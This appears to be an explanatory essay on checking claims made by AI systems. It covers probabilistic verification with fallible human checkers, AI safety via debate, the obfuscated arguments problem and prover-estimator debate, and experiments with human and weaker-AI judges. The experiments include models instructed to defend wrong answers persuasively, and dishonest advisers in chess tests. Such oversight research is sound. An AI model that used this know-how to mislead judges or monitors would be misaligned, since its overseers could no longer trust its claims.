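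Security is now a bigger worry than speed. The Ethereum Foundation wants proofs smaller than 300 kilobytes that a cheat would need about 2¹²⁸ steps to forge, but many systems reach their security targets only by assuming unproved mathematical conjectures. Relying on such conjectures looks riskier since AI systems disproved several long-standing ones in the autumn of 2026. The software can also have bugs. *Introducing zkvmBlast* (Chaliasos, Ochoa and Thakore, 2026) presents a tool that runs the same program on many of these systems and looks for disagreements, including faults that would let a prover convince a checker of something false.

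A delegated computation proves only that a particular program produced a particular output, which doesn't by itself show that a choice is optimal. In principle, one machine could run the 24-day check of the 85,900-point tour and attach a short proof that the program accepted the tour, so nobody else would have to repeat the check. Producing the proof would take much longer than the check itself, and readers would still have to trust that the checking program is correct.

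### When the checker makes mistakes

All these protocols assume a checker that never slips. An organiser comparing times late in the evening will sometimes misread one. Zhang and colleagues allow for this with two numbers. The first, q, is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. It has to come from the task itself, for example from a random draw, Freivalds' test or an exact checker such as Lean. The second, c, is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case every mistake lets a false claim through, so it passes with probability at most

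1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. After each passed check, they divide the score by this number, which makes the score grow. They reject the claim at the first failed check, accept it when the score reaches 20, and reject it if they run out of time first.

With this rule, the person accepts a false claim at most 5% of the time. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability at most ½, so that each pass doubles the score. A failure drops the score to zero, so its average never rises above 1. If the score reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its average would exceed 1. The argument holds even if the machine adapts its answers to everything the person has asked, as long as q and c are right at every stage.

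True claims are where the human errors hurt. Suppose a person uses Freivalds' test, for which q is ½, and that the person and the machine each do their part of a round correctly 99% of the time. The guarantees then depend on the number of rounds:

| Rounds, all of which must pass | False claim accepted at most | True claim accepted at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.3% |
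| 5 | 3.3% | 90.4% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 88.6% |

Every extra round gives both false and true claims another chance to fail. If the person wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones, the review must have exactly five rounds. Longer reviews may be worse than this table suggests, because a person with a fixed amount of energy has less for each check.

Zhang and colleagues also arrive at five rounds in a similar example, and compare this with multiplying the two matrices in full. Full multiplication is exact, but they assume that a person gets it right only 93.8% of the time, so they can guarantee only that it accepts at most 6.2% of false claims, which misses the target. The comparison depends on that assumption. If the long calculation were half as demanding in their model, it would meet both targets, accepting at least 96.6% of true claims (compared with 91.1% for the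 five short checks) and at most 3.4% of false ones (compared with 3.3%).

Verification works much less well for the schedule. With 100 requirements and a person who is right 90% of the time, the score reaches 20 only after 332 passed checks. The chance of that person getting all 332 right is less than one in a trillion, so there is practically no guarantee that a correct schedule will ever be accepted. An organiser who uses four questions in five to follow up suspicions needs 1,663 passes, because only the random checks count in the proof. An organiser who has time for just 20 checks always rejects the schedule, whether or not it is correct.

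Reading the whole list is better here too. If the organiser gets each check right 99.9% of the time, they have about a 90% chance of checking all 100 requirements without a mistake, compared with 74% for the 299 random checks they would need instead.

The rule of rejecting a schedule at the first failed check is also stricter than a sensible organiser would be. A failed check identifies two entries, and anyone can look at them again before rejecting the schedule. The second look adds another chance to miss a real conflict, so the guarantee would need to be recalculated, but it seems well worth it for a simple comparison of times. For arithmetic, the formula probably overstates the chance of accepting a false claim, because an error in carrying out Freivalds' test is much more likely to make two equal answers look different than to make two different answers match.

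The theory takes c as given, and nobody has measured it for checks like these. An average success rate would not be enough, because c must hold for every answer the machine might give, including accurate answers presented confusingly. Zhang and colleagues mention a discouraging 2020 experiment by Saunders and others, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of single steps varied widely, and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

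In Zhang and colleagues' own simulations, one LLM answered questions and a second challenged its answers. The simulations had no human participants and left out the random checks and the score that the theorems require. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 checked its answers. The answers that the checker accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. When they told the answering model to defend a wrong answer, the checker accepted it in 6% of cases, or 9% when the instructions also encouraged it to defend the answer convincingly against a smaller model.

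The same pair did badly on 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam. The checker accepted 32% of the wrong initial answers unchanged and only 25% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest the checker may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. They propose a study comparing three groups of people given the same total time: one does a single long check, one does a set of short checks on fixed evidence, and one does the same short checks with evidence on request.

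## Lay judges hearing two AI systems argue

A conference organiser can compare a machine's schedule with the speakers' own records. A *lay judge*, meaning a person without expertise in a subject who must decide which claim about it to accept, may have no records to consult or be unable to understand them. Two engineers may disagree in court about whether a bridge was safe, and a juror who can't follow either one's calculations still has to decide between them. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. He listed five kinds of evidence:

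- How the experts argue. A novice who can't tell whether the premises are true may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other does not.
- How many other experts agree with each of them.
- What people qualified to assess experts think of them, including degrees and other credentials.
- Whether either has an interest in the answer. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug companies as sponsors.
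- How often each has been right before.

Goldman thought that track records might be the best of these, because many of an expert's answers become easy for a novice to check later. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. Track records help less with claims that a choice was the best one. Anyone can see that a car runs after a repair, but a novice can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have worked.

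Counting experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each expert is right 80% of the time. One expert's support raises the probability to 80%, and support from a second, independent expert raises it to 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%. If the second expert repeats whatever the first says, the probability stays at 80%. Goldman showed that the second opinion also adds nothing if the second expert is equally likely to agree with the first whether the first is right or wrong.

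In *When experts disagree*, David Coady accepts that siding with the majority is often a bad idea, but argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add weight. If twenty family doctors repeat everything a certain surgeon says, they don't provide twenty separate opinions about an operation. Their agreement can still add weight, though, because they chose which surgeon to follow and may have chosen well.

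*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (Levy 2024) objects that applying Goldman's criteria well takes expertise. Scientists routinely rely on one another's work, and only someone who knows a field can say whether its members do so too much. A novice therefore can't easily assess the charge that climate scientists agree because of groupthink. Levy also expects skilled debaters to outshine real experts who lack that skill. He concludes that people mostly use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which doesn't help someone who trusts the wrong sources to begin with. I find this convincing about judging arguments and counting how many experts agree, but less so about track records that anyone can check, such as correct eclipse predictions.

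### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A structured debate might avoid some of these difficulties, because the judge can rule on one small point instead of on who argued better overall. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems each give an answer and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which one said the most true and useful things, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say this claim has to be tested in each setting.

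One of their examples is the question of where to go on vacation. Alice, one of the systems, says Alaska. The judge doesn't know whether a better destination exists, but if the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough, and the judge never has to go through the whole list. Bob, the other system, wins by naming a better destination, so Alice can be sure of winning only if she starts with the best one.

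A judge may also compare two options wrongly at first. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a traveller should go. Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer than Alice's choice. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

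In the vacation debate, the judge accepts Alice's answer if there is a destination x such that, for every destination y that Bob could name, x is at least as good as y. More turns allow claims with more layers of "there is" and "for every". Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can run any polynomial-time check and the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play by both sides settles every problem in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. A debate judge doesn't need to ask random questions, as the checker in an interactive proof does, but does need two strong debaters with opposite aims.

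Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can narrow a large dispute to one checkable step. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She has to split her total between the two halves of the range, and says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. If her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers is too. Bob points to the upper half, where the true count is 10, and Alice has to split her 11. They continue until only one number is left:

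| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 99 | 1 | 0 |

The judge divides 99 by 3 and rules for Bob. The judge's only other task is to check that each pair of counts adds up. Doubling the range adds one more split, so 60 splits are enough for a billion billion numbers. If Alice had given the right count at the start and split it correctly, Bob could not have pointed to a false half.

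The judge does little work, but Bob has to know which half is wrong every time, and he may have to do the whole count to find out. The 2018 theory allowed the honest side an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. However, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge.

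Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only", because nobody expects real AI systems to play perfectly. They ran one small experiment, in which two programs argued over which digit was in an image, revealing single pixels to a judging program. When the judge saw six pixels, the debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Imperfect play matters a great deal when the question is which option is best. If neither system thinks of a destination better than Alaska, Alice wins even if one exists. Her win shows only that Bob found nothing better, which is weak evidence that Alaska is best, just as the failure to improve on a mathematical record was weak evidence that the record was optimal. The risk is greater if both debaters are copies of one system, because they may overlook the same options. KataGo kept its weakness in Go through long training against itself, probably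 for a similar reason.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument contains a mistake, but neither can say where it is. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains the problem using prime numbers and reports that it also arose on its own in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

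Let x be a number with hundreds of digits that is the product of two different primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice says that x is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of x into ten intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor of x. Exactly one of these ten statements is false.

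Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that one of the statements is false, but he can only guess which, with a one in ten chance of picking the right interval. If Alice splits that interval into ten again, and then once more, his chance of picking correctly all three times is one in a thousand. At the end, the judge will almost certainly check a number that does not divide x, and rule for Alice.

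A claim that no option is better has the same form, because it splits into claims about separate groups of options. A debater may have good reason to think a better option exists but be unable to name one. For example, OpenAI's October proof about matrix multiplication showed that faster methods exist but did not construct one.

The 2025 protocol changes what Bob has to do. He no longer has to find the mistake:

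1. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each is true.
3. Alice picks one of them and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses in proportion to it if she doesn't. For the ten intervals, Bob can give each statement a probability of 90%. Suppose Alice picks one at random and says that 90% is too low. When the truth is revealed, she gains 0.1 if the statement is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she no longer gains on average from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

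If Alice is right, she can expect a positive score as long as she can answer every smaller claim the debate might reach and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong.

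Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies found effective. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which makes the argument 4-stable. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most 4%. If an argument instead has 100 steps that must all hold, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that its conclusion is wrong can be as high as 100%.

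The protocol rejects a true claim when every available argument for it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. But it seriously limits the protocol's use for claims of optimality, because proofs of such claims tend to resemble the 100-step argument. A proof that no tour is shorter must cover every case, and one overlooked case may contain a shorter tour.

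The protection against false claims doesn't depend on stability, but Bob needs more computing power than Alice. In the proof, his work grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her claims into only a few parts at a time. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

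### What happened when people judged debates

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In a similar test in 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped both people and weaker AI judges. But some of that benefit may have come from debaters passing on facts from the hidden text. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when no information was hidden from AI judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

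Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested people without giving the debaters any hidden text. They collected 507 human judgments on ten technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one was that it never sustained a fusion reaction.

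Participants, who were not allowed to look anything up, first chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Another group questioned a single adviser, a copy of the same model that defended either the true or the false statement. Carro and colleagues balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic.

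| What people did | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Questioned a single adviser (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question (89 people) | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, majority vote of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, vote weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate changed 23 people's minds, 19 to the true statement and 4 to the false one. Because more people had started with the false statement, 13 or 14 of the 23 would have ended up right even if switching had nothing to do with the truth. The actual number was higher, which suggests that the arguments helped people recognize what was true. The single adviser changed more minds, 34 out of 80, but 16 moved to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73.

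Debate looks better than a single adviser, but the comparison isn't conclusive. After the arguments, the debate group was right 8.8 percentage points more often, but the groups were small, and the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −6 to +24 points.

### How far to trust one verdict

Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy on average. The debate group started well below that, so part of its rise to 57.6% only brought it back to chance. Its improvement over its own earlier answers was statistically significant, but its final accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from chance. The group got 53 of 92 answers right, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%.

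If lay judges' true accuracy is 57.6%, someone who relies on one judge's verdict will be wrong about 42% of the time. The risk also depends on the judge's prior belief. Judges who began with a true belief about the topic were right 70% of the time after the debate, while those who began with a false one were right only 44% of the time.

A judge's confidence helps somewhat in deciding which verdicts to trust. Carro and colleagues pooled the judgments of people who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, and 61.3% were right. Of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, but these made up only about a quarter of the pool.

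Voting in groups of three was the most accurate method. Carro and colleagues formed the groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate. When each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 54% to 76% if we treat the groups as independent. That is probably better than chance, but still wrong about one time in three. The weighted vote was right in 86% of groups where most members had started with a true general belief and in 44% of the others.

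Most of this gain is what one would expect from simple arithmetic. If three judges are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority is right with probability

0.576³ + 3 × 0.576² × 0.424 ≈ 61%,

which is close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found for an ordinary majority vote. By the same reasoning, it would take about 115 independent judges for the majority to be right 95% of the time. But people who read the same debate may fall for the same bad argument, and Goldman's point about experts applies to them as well. Extra votes add little if the voters share their mistakes.

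Group discussion did not make people more accurate. In groups that discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes, 63.0% of members were right beforehand and 62.2% afterward, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, participants held a written discussion with two AI systems, one defending each statement. The share who were right rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

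These figures come from fairly easy questions, which were about unfamiliar facts and did not require long chains of reasoning. No experts in the ten fields checked the statements. Debate might help more on harder questions, but the arguments might also be harder to follow.

### When the judge is a weaker AI system

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many developers would like weaker AI systems to judge stronger ones. Carro and colleagues found no reliable benefit from debate with AI judges. When they didn't assign the judges any beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. These judges probably knew many of the facts already, so most of them had little to gain from debate.

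Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, gave AI judges 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, all with answers that a computer can check. A stronger model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and the weaker judge then decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, there was no critic, and the proposer defended its answer.

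Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. They scored the judges on how well they recognized both right and wrong answers, so that a judge who approved everything would do badly. The critic improved the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections instead of just summarizing them. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

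Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected hardly changed. A critic can refute a program with a single input on which it fails, and the judge only has to work through that input. But no single input can show that a program is right on every input, just as no single route can show that a tour is the shortest.

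In these tests, a single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the judges. In the theory of debate, however, a limited judge needs the extra rounds to decide problems beyond NP.

### From the true statement to the best choice

In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, one of the two statements was always true, but a judge looking for the best option can't assume that the debate includes it. If there are many options, the judge also has to get several comparisons right. Suppose a judge compares eight options in a three-round knockout and picks the better of each pair 57.6% of the time. The best option then wins with probability 0.576³, or about 19%, compared with 12.5% if the judge guesses. With the weighted vote's accuracy of 65.3%, it wins about 28% of the time.

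Chess allows a more direct test, because strong programs can evaluate a move afterwards. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes two kinds of AI adviser, one trained to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player would not know which kind was advising them.

*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes an informal game of this type with human advisers. Alex, an amateur, played against a computer with help from three stronger players, one honest and two dishonest. He won, but afterwards thought it 70% likely that one of the dishonest advisers was the honest one. He had focused on judging the moves instead of the people, and found it much easier to evaluate a suggested move than to think of a good one. That fits the idea that checking is easier than searching, but the computer played badly, and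 the advisers were not far above Alex's level. In the only other game Zane organised, a player who was new to chess lost.

Even in the game he won, Alex was comparing the moves his advisers suggested and did not have to decide whether a move was the best one available. Endings with up to seven pieces would allow a stricter test, because the tablebases show which moves keep a win or a draw. Experimenters could have two advisers argue over whether a move is the best in such a position, ask a lay judge to decide, and check the verdict without relying on either adviser.
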